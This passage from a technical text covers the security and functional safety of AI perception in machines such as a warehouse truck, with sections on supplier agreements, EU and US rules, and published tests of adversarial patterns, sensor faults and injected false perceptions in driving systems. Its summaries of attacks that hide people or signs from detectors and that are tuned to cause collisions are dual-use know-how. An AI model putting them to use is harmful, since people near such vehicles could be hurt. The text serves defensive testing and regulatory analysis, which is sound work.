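A supplier that sells one detector to many customers has to develop it without knowing their systems. ISO 26262 calls such a product a safety element out of context. The supplier assumes how the detector will be used and derives safety requirements from that assumed use, and the integrator later checks whether the assumptions hold in the actual vehicle. If they don't, either the component or the vehicle has to change.

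ISO/SAE 21434 has a parallel rule for cybersecurity. A supplier that develops a component out of context documents the intended use and outside connections it assumed, and the integrator must validate these assumptions. A supplier might assume that a gateway filters all messages from the internet. The truck sends lists over a local network but receives updates by radio, so the integrator would have to check both routes.

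When two companies share the security work, ISO/SAE 21434 requires them to agree on a cybersecurity interface agreement before that work begins. The agreement:

- names a contact person on each side
- assigns each security activity to the customer, the supplier or both
- lists the information and documents they will exchange
- sets milestones
- defines when the supplier's security support ends.

An interface agreement assigns work to companies, whereas an assume-guarantee contract specifies how components behave. If the contract requires the planner to accept only signed lists, for example, the agreement would name the company that issues the keys and the one that replaces them after a theft. For a trained model, the companies should add items that ordinary software doesn't need, such as who may use warehouse images for retraining, who keeps the training data records, and how the integrator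 can test the model without receiving its weights.

The table shows one possible division for the truck.

| Task | Supplier of the camera model | Integrator of the truck | Operator of the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | States assumptions and known weaknesses | Checks them against the truck and the site | Reports how people really use the aisles |
| Data and weights | Controls who can change them and signs releases | Tests with images the supplier has never seen | Decides which warehouse images may leave the site |
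| Containment | Flags images outside the stated conditions | Provides the scanner, stopping zone and fallback | Keeps lenses clean and stopping zones unchanged |
| Access | Protects its release system | Closes debug ports and separates networks | Manages logins and technicians' laptops |
| Updates | States which assumptions and promises changed | Repeats the affected tests and approves the release | Installs it and watches for new behaviour |
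| Attacks and accidents | Investigates the model and warns all customers | Investigates the truck and can halt the fleet | Stops the truck, keeps the logs and informs the integrator |
| End of support | Announces the date well in advance | Finds a replacement or restricts the truck's use | Retires the truck or fences it off |

The companies also need to settle who decides when they disagree. Suppose the supplier discovers that the model misses people in a new type of jacket, but the integrator thinks the scanner will still detect them, and the operator has a week of urgent orders. Unless the agreement names someone who has the authority to stop the trucks, they will probably keep running during the dispute.

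### What operators should demand and do

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies tells owners and operators of critical infrastructure to define roles with the manufacturer of the AI system, the supplier of the plant equipment, and any integrator or managed service provider. One reason is to avoid confusion over liability after an incident.

Much of the guidance concerns what operators should obtain from vendors, preferably by contract:

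- details of every AI feature in a product, since some devices now arrive with AI built in
- a software bill of materials, which lists a product's software components, and information about where the models come from and run
- notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- a policy on how the vendor may use the plant's data
- the ability to run without a permanent internet connection
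- conditions under which the operator can switch AI features off.

The duty to give notice covers more than ordinary vulnerability disclosure. A detector that misses people in dark coats may have no software flaw, so a supplier whose policy covers only vulnerabilities could leave the problem unreported. The bill of materials helps less here because, according to CISA, its minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software. It may therefore list an image library but not the photographs used to train the model.

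Operators themselves should keep an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them, which is effectively a first draft of a dependency graph. They should test new AI on separate equipment before it reaches the plant, and log its inputs and outputs under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. They should also set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Staff need to keep practising manual operation and should know how to check an AI output against another sensor or their own senses. The agencies also want data to flow out of the plant's network to the AI without giving the AI permanent inbound access.

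The guidance states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants and that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety.

All of this is voluntary, and its main weakness is that it depends on the buyer's bargaining power. A national grid operator can insist on an off switch and a notification clause, while a warehouse with six trucks will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Laws can put duties directly on the vendor.

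### The EU AI Act on robustness and security

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, calls the company that puts an AI system on the market the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. These include AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. They also include AI for the uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity.

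Article 15 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and treats accidents and attacks separately. A high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in itself or its surroundings, and backups can help achieve this. It must also resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter its use, outputs or performance. Measures against these attempts must suit the circumstances and risks and, where appropriate, address data poisoning, tampered pretrained components, inputs designed to mislead the model, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

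*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) concludes that the robustness and cybersecurity duties both require resilience against disruptions to performance, and points to difficulties in putting them into practice. One is that Article 15 contains no numbers. It leaves the measurement of accuracy and robustness to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage, so engineers still need their own sets of disturbances and thresholds.

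*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, concludes that the Act's cybersecurity duty applies to the AI system as a whole and not directly to its internal components, such as models. A model with a known weakness can therefore be part of a compliant system if other measures compensate for it. The report interprets the draft law, but Article 15 of the final Act also places the duty on "high-risk AI systems". The Act does set separate cybersecurity duties for the most powerful general-purpose models.

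This reading is technically realistic, since no one can yet make a detector immune to every printed pattern. But it doesn't settle what counts as the AI system. If the system is the whole truck, the scanner clearly counts as a compensating measure. If it is only the camera model and its software, as a safety component of the truck, the provider may have to show more resilience in the model itself.

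### Duties along the supply chain

Article 25 determines when responsibility moves from one company to another. According to activemind.legal's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. It also becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of an ordinary AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

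If a company uses the photo archive's person detector to stop the moving arm of a radiotherapy machine when someone is in the way, that company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The detector's supplier must then cooperate, and the European Commission's *Article 25* gives the current list of what this includes: technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. But the supplier doesn't have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the licence could leave the new provider with full responsibility and no help, which would be a good reason to choose another detector.

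For planned supply relationships, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its parts. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. It resembles a cybersecurity interface agreement with legal force. Companies that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. If the detector's supplier started from a pretrained vision network released under such a licence, the network's developer may therefore have no duty to explain the training data to anyone.

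CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles assume. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) lists responsibility gaps and the transfer of liability among the criticisms of the Act. In the truck example, one company may collect the images, another train the model, a third adapt it to the truck's camera and a fourth host the update service, each with a contract only with its neighbour in the chain.

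### What changed in July 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. Four of its changes affect safety-critical components.

The main rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 15 and 25, now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. These are delays of 16 and 12 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. If at least one unit of a system was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, the provider can keep selling the same type without meeting the new rules, as long as its design does not change significantly. This exemption is convenient for manufacturers, but it rewards them for keeping an old design even where a redesign would make the system safer.

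**Machinery.** The Act applies in full to high-risk AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. Only a few of its articles apply directly to high-risk AI in products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, and each sector's own law is supposed to incorporate the requirements. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so Articles 15 and 25 no longer apply directly to AI in the warehouse truck. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

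The new machinery requirements must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 15, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incident reporting, but they need not reflect Article 25. Unless the Commission goes further than it must, the truck's integrator will have to protect against data poisoning but will have no right under the AI Act to a written agreement with the company that holds the data.

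The amendment still defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. It specifies that a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. According to the recitals, the provider determines that purpose. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of assistance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control does not qualify.

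A supplier might therefore be tempted to describe a safety model as a convenience. A further paragraph limits the scope for this by counting AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, regardless of the exclusion. The positioning model is a safety component if an error could send the truck off the loading dock, even if its only purpose is to shorten routes. This further paragraph mentions only health and safety, whereas the definition also includes property, so it is unclear how to treat a stacking optimiser that can crush goods but not people.

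The hydrogen forecaster described earlier probably meets the first half of the definition, since its purpose is to help operators prevent a flammable mixture. To be high-risk, it would also have to belong to a product that needs an outside assessment or fall within one of the uses in Annex III.

The amendment tightened the supply-chain duties in Article 25 where they still apply. It specified what an initial provider must hand over, explicitly added AI models to the supplies that need a written agreement, and made breaches of both duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

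### The argument over simplification

The case for the amendment starts with delays to both the national authorities and the standards companies were meant to use to comply. According to the recitals, keeping the original dates would have raised costs significantly and without justification. For machinery, the European Union added that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap. For example, a truck manufacturer would have had to satisfy two laws for the same brakes. The amendment's stated aim is to simplify compliance without reducing protection.

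European trade unions opposed the simplification package, arguing that it weakens protection for workers. The objection has some merit for machinery, because the people beside a machine are mostly employees. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. It also requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system and report serious incidents to the provider. None of these duties will now apply directly to the truck because of its safety function, and Article 26 is missing from the list of provisions that the machinery requirements must reflect. Workers keep their rights under general health and safety law, but that law does not specifically require employers to tell them that a trained model decides when the truck slows down.

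Lawmakers disagreed too. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the expected April agreement slipped because of unresolved disputes over Annex I.

The argument for a single set of machinery rules seems sound for technical requirements, since a machine builder must already assess all of a machine's hazards together. It is weaker for the duties companies owe to each other and to workers. The Machinery Regulation mainly covers the product and those who put it on the market, so duties dropped from the AI Act may not be carried over. The outcome depends on what the Commission adopts by August 2028.

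### Duties of component makers and machine builders

Two other EU laws apply to the truck sooner than the AI requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, including components sold separately, so the supplier of the camera model is itself a manufacturer under the Act. It must assess cybersecurity risks, ship the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect it against tampering, list its main software components and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years.

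The integrator has the same duties for the truck. It must also exercise due diligence when it builds in other companies' components, and tell their makers about any vulnerability it finds in them. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and most road vehicles, which have their own rules.

A high-risk AI system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. The European Union repeated this rule in the amended AI Act to make it easier to find. The rule does not cover accuracy or robustness, so a signed update and a list of software libraries do not show whether the system works when low sun shines through the loading door.

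The truck comes under the Machinery Directive until 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation begins to apply. The regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. Under its clause on protection against corruption, manufacturers must identify and protect the software and data that safety depends on, and the machine must record interventions in that software. The machine must also keep, for five years, a log of the safety software versions installed after sale.

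Under the regulation, software can be a safety component. If the supplier sells the camera model separately for a safety function, the supplier has to assess conformity, issue a declaration and apply the CE mark. If it sells that model as a general-purpose detector, the integrator has these duties. An operator can also take on a manufacturer's duties by substantially modifying the truck. Shortening the scanner's stopping zone might count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not foresee the change and the truck then needs new protective devices.

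The regulation requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions if they have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A model that learns during operation clearly fits that description, but it is less clear whether a model whose weights stay fixed between updates does. If it doesn't, and nothing else about the truck requires an outside assessment, the camera model may not be high-risk under the AI Act either, in which case the future AI requirements for machinery would not apply to it.

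The table shows how matters stand on 5 December 2026.

| Rules | Apply from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | 11 September 2026 | In application |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Machinery Directive still applies |
| AI Act, high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | 11 December 2027 | Not yet in application |
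| AI Act, high-risk AI in Section A products | 2 August 2028 | Postponed from 2 August 2027 |
| AI requirements for machinery | By 2 August 2028 | Commission must adopt them |

### Reporting incidents

After an attack on the truck, several companies may have to report, to different authorities and within different periods.

| Law | Who reports | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers, including component suppliers | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | Warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report later |
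| NIS 2 Directive, through national law | Operators in listed sectors, such as energy and health | Significant incidents | Warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report within a month |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

The reporting duty in the Cyber Resilience Act already covers products sold before the Act's other rules apply, so the truck's manufacturer can't ignore an attack on an older model. Article 73 of the AI Act has not been postponed, but the rules that define a high-risk system have been, so Article 73 can have little practical effect before December 2027.

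The operator is usually the first to notice a problem, so reports start there. If warehouse staff log a near miss as "truck braked late" and restart the truck, the supplier may never learn that someone had hung a printed pattern in the aisle. The contract should require the operator to save the images and report near misses within a day or so, since the supplier's 24-hour reporting period starts only when it becomes aware of an exploited vulnerability. The model's susceptibility to such a pattern probably counts as a vulnerability, because the law defines the term broadly as an exploitable weakness or flaw, but a company that looks only for coding errors may not recognise it.

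### Medical devices in the United States

US law on medical devices concentrates the duty on one company. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since 29 March 2023 to "cyber devices", meaning devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. An infusion pump with a networked dosing model would normally qualify.

The company that applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell the pump must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. It must have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems, which can include the server that sends updates, are secure. It must provide patches for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular schedule, and for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. The application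 must include a software bill of materials covering commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

Section 524B places no duty on the company that trained the dosing model. The pump's manufacturer has to get what it needs from that supplier by contract, much like the operators CISA advises. It has more leverage than they do because, if the supplier won't cooperate, the manufacturer may be unable to complete its application, and the supplier loses the sale.

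Under separate reporting rules, hospitals have ten working days to notify the FDA and the manufacturer if a device may have caused a death, and to notify the manufacturer if it may have caused a serious injury. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, but five working days if they must act quickly to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

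This arrangement makes it easier to know whom to hold responsible than a chain of providers, suppliers and deployers. But it binds the model's supplier only through the manufacturer. If a supplier sells its model to five pump manufacturers and one of them discovers a weakness, section 524B does not oblige the supplier to warn the other four. In Europe, the Cyber Resilience Act requires component suppliers to inform users of actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products, but it excludes medical devices. Each supply contract for a dosing model should therefore require the supplier to warn its other customers.

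## Testing the whole system under faults and attacks

When a supplier warns that its camera model has a weakness, the integrator still has to find out whether that weakness can make the truck hit someone. Testing the model alone can't show this, because the rest of the truck may correct a wrong output or make it worse.

### Attack success rate and system violation rate

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that make the AI component give a wrong output. The system violation rate is the share of runs in which the whole system does something unsafe or forbidden. For the truck, an attempt might be one camera image and a run might be one complete drive down an aisle.

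Comparing only attack success rates can make the less dangerous attack look worse. Suppose, ignoring the scanner, that the truck drives at 3 metres per second towards a person who comes into view 14 metres away. One poster hides the person in every image until the truck is 7 metres away, and in none after that. Its attack success rate, measured from 14 metres down to 4, is 70%, but the truck still has plenty of room to stop. Another poster hides the person only between 7 and 4 metres, which gives a rate of 30% over the same range. The tracker drops the person after half a second, and by the time it accepts them again the truck is too close to stop.

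The system violation rate can mislead too. It may be zero only because the testers used a slow truck, fresh brakes and a dry floor. The attack success rate is then the only sign that the model is weak and that something else is keeping people safe. It also helps locate the cause of a violation. If the truck hits someone who was on the list, the problem is further downstream. Testers should record both rates in the same runs.

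### Testing at three levels

| Level | What the team runs | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The camera model on images with and without a disturbance | How often the list is wrong, at what distance and for how long | Whether the truck does anything unsafe |
| Interface | The planner and brake controller, with errors written into the list of people | Which errors the rest of the truck tolerates | Whether anyone can cause those errors |
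| Closed loop | The whole truck, simulated or real | Whether a disturbance leads to a violation | How often an attack will happen, or what happens in untested scenes |

Model tests are most useful when the pass mark is based on the vehicle's physical limits, such as its stopping distance. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) test whether vision models recognise a stop sign confidently before the car reaches its stopping distance. In their mostly simulated tests, poor light from fog or a low sun impaired recognition most. At 48 km/h with a one-second reaction time, the car's stopping distance is about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt, so the same detector can pass on a dry road and fail on a wet one. The truck's stopping distances are 3.6 metres on a dry floor and 5.1 metres on a wet one.

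Interface tests use the same idea as the perception error models described earlier. An attacker who can forge messages between the camera model and the planner can produce any of these errors directly, so interface tests also test the system against that kind of attack.

In a closed loop, each action changes what the camera sees next. A replayed recording lacks this feedback, so it can't reproduce effects such as the camera tipping when the truck brakes hard.

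The three levels work best in sequence. Model tests show which errors an attacker can cause, interface tests show which of those errors are dangerous, and closed-loop tests focus on the dangerous ones. At every level, the team also needs to run the same scenes without disturbance for comparison.

### Published stop-sign attacks in a complete driving system

For years, researchers who fooled stop-sign detectors with printed patterns mostly reported how often the detector failed. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether those failures would also make a car run the stop sign. They printed altered signs from three published attacks, filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and ran the videos through four detectors of the time. They then simulated a driving system with a tracker, a planner and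 a speed controller, and withheld sign detections from it at the failure rates they had measured.

The most successful attack fooled its detector 71.2% of the time, but no simulated car ran a stop sign in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

The tracker made the difference, because trackers of this kind drop an object only after several misses in a row. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. Between 20 and 15 metres, one of the detectors still found the altered sign in 90.4% of images. If the tracker drops an object after six misses in a row, and the misses are independent, the chance that the detector misses the sign in six particular images is 0.096⁶, or less than one in a million. The car was therefore tracking the sign before it had to brake.

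The 71.2% figure also makes the attack look stronger than it was. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and in the five farthest ranges the detector couldn't find even a clean sign. Averaging the clean-sign results in the same way gives a "success rate" of 66.4% with no attack.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the whole driving system, to work best at the distances where a missed sign could still change the outcome. Violation rates, which had been zero, rose by about 70 percentage points on average, and in three of the six combinations of attack and speed the car ran the sign every time. The attack success rate against the component rose by only about 18 points.

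Even the original attacks caused harm under some conditions. In tests at 35 miles per hour with varied tracker settings and braking force, one unmodified attack caused violations in up to half of the runs with gentle braking and in none with hard braking. A patterned T-shirt that hides its wearer from detectors led to collisions in 47% of runs on average. With one detector, the collision rate rose from 0% at 25 miles per hour to 10% at 30 and 60% at 35, because a faster car must detect the person from farther away. The T-shirt results matter more for the warehouse truck than the stop-sign results do, and they suggest that a lower speed limit could help protect against such attacks.

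The design combines real images with simulated driving, so it can show how a measured detection rate affects a particular tracker and set of brakes. It is weaker as a forecast for real roads:

- The attackers had full knowledge of the detectors, which a real attacker might lack.
- The simulator withheld each detection at random. Real misses tend to come in clusters, which are more likely to make a tracker drop the sign.
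- Ten runs without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of up to 26%.

### Tests on four commercial vehicle models

Some of the same researchers later tested production cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried altered signs on four vehicle models from popular brands. Two of the models could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, which gave five functions to attack. With six versions of each altered sign, there were 30 combinations. The researchers tested each combination three times, driving at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

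The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks on unfamiliar research models.

The other two combinations succeeded in all three runs. Both defeated the stop-sign function of the same vehicle model, although its speed-limit function resisted every attack. One of these two attacks had a success rate below 20% in its original paper, while the attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, never worked on any car. Published success rates were therefore a poor guide to which product would fail. The low average also understates the risk to owners of the one vulnerable model. The researchers reported the vulnerability to the manufacturer but did not name the model.

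Testing real cars removes the doubts about simulated perception, but this design has its own limits. The researchers could not see inside the cars' software, and an attacker who bought one of the cars and practised on it might do better. If all three attempts with a given combination failed, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%. Wang and colleagues consider a different result unlikely, because a car has many chances to detect the sign each time it approaches, but they could not test much longer without the daylight changing. The tests also recorded only whether the car displayed the sign on its dashboard, not whether it would have braked.

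### Signs that the car remembers

Part of the explanation may be that some cars keep signs in memory. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four vehicle models still reacted to the hidden sign after 60 seconds. An ordinary tracker would normally have dropped it within about three seconds.

Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. To hide a real sign, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, because one detection is enough for the car to remember it. To make a false sign appear, the attack has to work only once. If there are m such moments, the attack succeeds at each with probability p, and the moments are independent, then

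P(sign stays hidden) = pᵐ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

Suppose the approach consists of 20 moments. An attack that hides the sign with 90% probability at each moment has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of hiding it throughout. An attack that makes a false sign appear with only 10% probability at each moment has a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of making one appear at least once.

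The result depends heavily on the number of moments, which Wang and colleagues assume to be between two and five in their numerical analysis. With five, the hiding attack would work 59% of the time and the false sign 41%, so hiding would again be more successful. The result depends just as much on the moments being independent. If a pattern either works throughout the approach or not at all, the probabilities stay at 90% and 10% however many moments there are.

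The researchers also reassessed earlier attacks by calculation rather than test drives, applying the formulas to measured success rates for each range of distance. One hiding attack had an average success rate of 87.1%, but an estimated 45.1% for the whole approach. A false-sign attack from the same paper averaged about a third of the hiding attack's rate, but its estimated rate for the whole approach was 87.6%.

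Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The vulnerable vehicle model remembered signs, and the only model that didn't remember them resisted all six attacks. Something else must have protected that model, perhaps a detector unlike the ones the researchers used to prepare the attacks.

The truck's designers face the same trade-off. If the truck remembered every person until it had passed the spot where it saw them, a poster would have to hide a person all the way down the aisle. But one false detection could then hold up the truck long after the image had returned to normal, and the remembered position would be wrong once a real person walked away. A defender of such a system needs to defeat a hiding attack only once per approach but has to prevent every false detection. The test plan therefore needs separate targets for real people who disappear from the list and for false detections.

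### Injecting sensor faults

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault and observing what the system does. The results are useful for security because an attacker can cause some of the same faults. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) developed a method called FADE and applied it to Baidu Apollo, a driving system that combines camera and laser data. They modelled 16 camera faults and 8 laser faults, such as a cracked lens or a sensor knocked out of line, and injected each one into 100 simulated traffic scenarios.

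Violations sometimes occur in Apollo without any fault, so FADE runs each scenario twice, once with the fault and once without. It counts a violation only if the run without the fault had none. A search algorithm then varies the fault's details to find the most harmful version. The table gives the average number of scenarios, out of 100, in which selected faults led to violations.

| Fault | Scenarios with violations |
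|---|---|
| Laser sensor tilted | 95 |
| Laser sensor shifted | 90.6 |
| Laser sensor with lost beams | 60.8 |
| Camera with a broken lens | 34.2 |
| Raindrops on the camera lens | 10.2 |
| Camera tilted | 0.6 |
| Mist on the camera lens | 0.2 |

Apollo tolerated a misaligned camera well because the laser data corrected the error, but the camera data could not correct for a misaligned laser sensor. Strong light was particularly harmful because it disabled both sensors at once, a common-cause failure. A shift in the camera's colour balance made Apollo misclassify a yellow traffic light as green and keep driving.

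The researchers then tried to reproduce some of the violations with a real vehicle running Apollo, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. On average, they reproduced 60% of the selected cases with a partly covered lens, 62% with dirt on the lens, about 80% with a shifted or tilted laser sensor, and 92% with strong light. This is good evidence that violations found in the simulator can often be reproduced on a real vehicle.

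Tian and colleagues used only cases that had already failed in simulation, so their results are weaker evidence about dangers the simulator missed. They did not check whether faults that looked harmless in simulation, such as mist, are harmless on a road. An integrator who wants to rely on a simulator should reproduce a sample of both the failures and the seemingly harmless cases.

The counts aren't accident frequencies either, because the search looks for the worst version of each fault. They also count a collision the same as a failure to reach the destination, since the researchers did not assess severity. FADE can show which faults the system tolerates badly and therefore which sensors need the most protection. The truck doesn't merge its sensor data as Apollo does, but the results still suggest testing early what happens when a bump against a rack tilts the scanner by a few degrees.

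### Injecting false perceptions

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) put errors directly into the information that passes from perception to control, instead of modelling the sensors. Their simulated car had to cross a one-way street on which five other cars had the right of way. They ran 18,356 simulations, 9,661 of them with injection switched on.

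The reported odds ratio measures the effect of injection on collisions. The odds are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without one, and the ratio is the odds with injection divided by the odds without it. The odds without injection were only about 0.01, so an odds ratio of 5 means a collision in roughly one run in 20.

| False perception | Odds ratio for a collision | Reduction in the smallest distance to another car |
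|---|---|---|
| A car is missing | 5.20 | 1.42 m |
| Part of the view is missing | 4.92 | 1.85 m |
| All cars appear at the wrong angle | 2.52 | 1.72 m |
| A car appears that doesn't exist | 2.23 | 1.60 m |
| The information arrives late | 1.81 | 1.11 m |
| All cars appear at the wrong distance | 1.46 (not significant) | 1.52 m |

Across all six types, the odds ratio was 3.09, but effects varied widely within each type. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect on collisions, while a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Rotating the perceived scene 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by about seven, but no rotation to the left had a significant effect. When the error affected only the third car in the row, collisions were rarer than in the baseline. Nascimento and colleagues attribute these differences to the layout of the crossing and the timing of the traffic, so the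 ranking in the table may not apply to another junction, let alone a warehouse.

The ratios also depend on the probability of injecting an error, which the researchers set at values from 1% to 50%. At 1% and 5%, collisions did not become significantly more likely, but at 50% the odds of a collision were 8.5 times the baseline.

The distances in the last column are harder to trust. In half of the test conditions, the simulator randomly determined at the start of each run whether to inject an error lasting the whole run. Given the probabilities used, only about 18% of these runs should have contained an error. Yet the smallest distance in each run, averaged over all these runs, was 1.73 metres below the baseline of 8.62 metres. If the runs without an error matched the baseline, those with one would have had to fall below it by about 9.5 metres on average, which is more than the baseline distance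 itself. Something besides the injected errors probably differed between the two sets of runs.

This undermines one of the paper's conclusions, that a wrong distance reduces the safety margin without causing noticeably more crashes. Recording the margin is still a sound idea, because the test team will want to know if a truck stops 5 centimetres from a person, even though that is not a violation.

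The design can show which errors a given controller tolerates, regardless of which sensor or model produced them. It can't show how likely the errors are, because the study contains no trained perception model, and its controller is deliberately simple. The simulator also timed the errors at random, whereas an attacker would choose when each one occurs.

### End-to-end driving models in a closed loop

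An end-to-end driving model computes a planned path or driving commands directly from sensor data. It may therefore have no list of detected people into which testers could insert errors, but they can still test the model and the closed loop. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models, TransFuser and InterFuser, in the CARLA simulator while disturbing only the camera images with blur, coloured stripes and patterns that suggest objects that aren't there. InterFuser has a safety controller that can restrict its actions.

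The driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor. For example, each collision with a pedestrian halves the score, and each red light the car runs multiplies it by 0.7. The table shows the effect of blur.

| Images with blur | TransFuser | InterFuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
| Every eleventh | 36 | 70 |
| Every fourth | 18 | 26 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

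TransFuser lost more than 99% of its score in the worst case. Blurring every eleventh image, about twice a second, caused two collisions. InterFuser usually lost less, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to its safety controller. But the controller also made the car so cautious that it ran out of time even without an attack.

A single score can hide whether a car drove dangerously or barely moved. When strong interference affected every image, TransFuser scored 0.26 because it drove about 3 metres and got stuck, with no collisions or other violations. With continuous blur it scored 0.13, after 11 collisions and 3 red lights. That difference would matter a great deal to warehouse staff, so the truck's testers should count unsafe actions and needless stops separately.

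The study shows that occasional disturbances can make these models fail in a closed loop, but its results aren't enough to rank the attacks reliably. All the runs used the same 1,130-metre route, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Some results look like chance. With medium interference in every fourth image, TransFuser still scored 100, but with the same interference in only every eleventh image, it scored 22. In a closed loop, a tiny change in steering can alter the traffic the car meets later, so testers have to repeat each condition many times, including the one without an attack.

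The researchers also added the disturbances to the images in software and did not show that anyone could sustain them against a moving car. Their disturbance detector labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly, but it was trained on the same three types of disturbance, and they assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

### A weakness that has not yet caused a failure

Suppose a poster hides a person from the camera model in 60% of images, but the truck stops in time in all 300 test runs. At 95% confidence, the violation rate with that poster is below 1% in the conditions tested. This result doesn't cover a poster designed to defeat the whole truck. In the stop-sign study, targeting the whole system instead of the model alone raised the violation rate from 0% to 100% in some combinations.

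The tester should therefore keep the weakness on record as an open problem and find out what prevented the collision. One way is to weaken each protection in simulation until the truck fails, such as by raising the speed, reducing the braking force or shortening the time for which the tracker keeps a person. For instance, if the planner receives the person's position when the truck is 4 metres away at 3 metres per second, the brakes must deliver at least 1.33 metres per second squared to stop it in time. The assumed value is 1.5, so worn brakes or a wet floor could use up the margin.

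Each protection that the team finds this way needs a requirement, a test and someone responsible for it. Otherwise a later update could make the tracker forget people sooner, perhaps to reduce needless stops, without anyone realizing that the old setting had protected people from the poster.

The team should also repeat the attack with the goal of causing a collision instead of a missed detection, using at least as much effort as a capable attacker would. The urgency of a repair depends on which protections still work if the attack succeeds. If the scanner can stop the truck even when the list is empty, and nobody can disable the scanner in the same attack, the supplier can fix the model in the next planned release. If only the tracker would prevent a collision, the operator should lower the speed limit now and keep it low until the fix has passed the same tests. If nobody can explain why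 the truck stopped, the team should treat the weakness as if it had already caused a collision.

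## Arguing that the system is acceptable and keeping the argument valid

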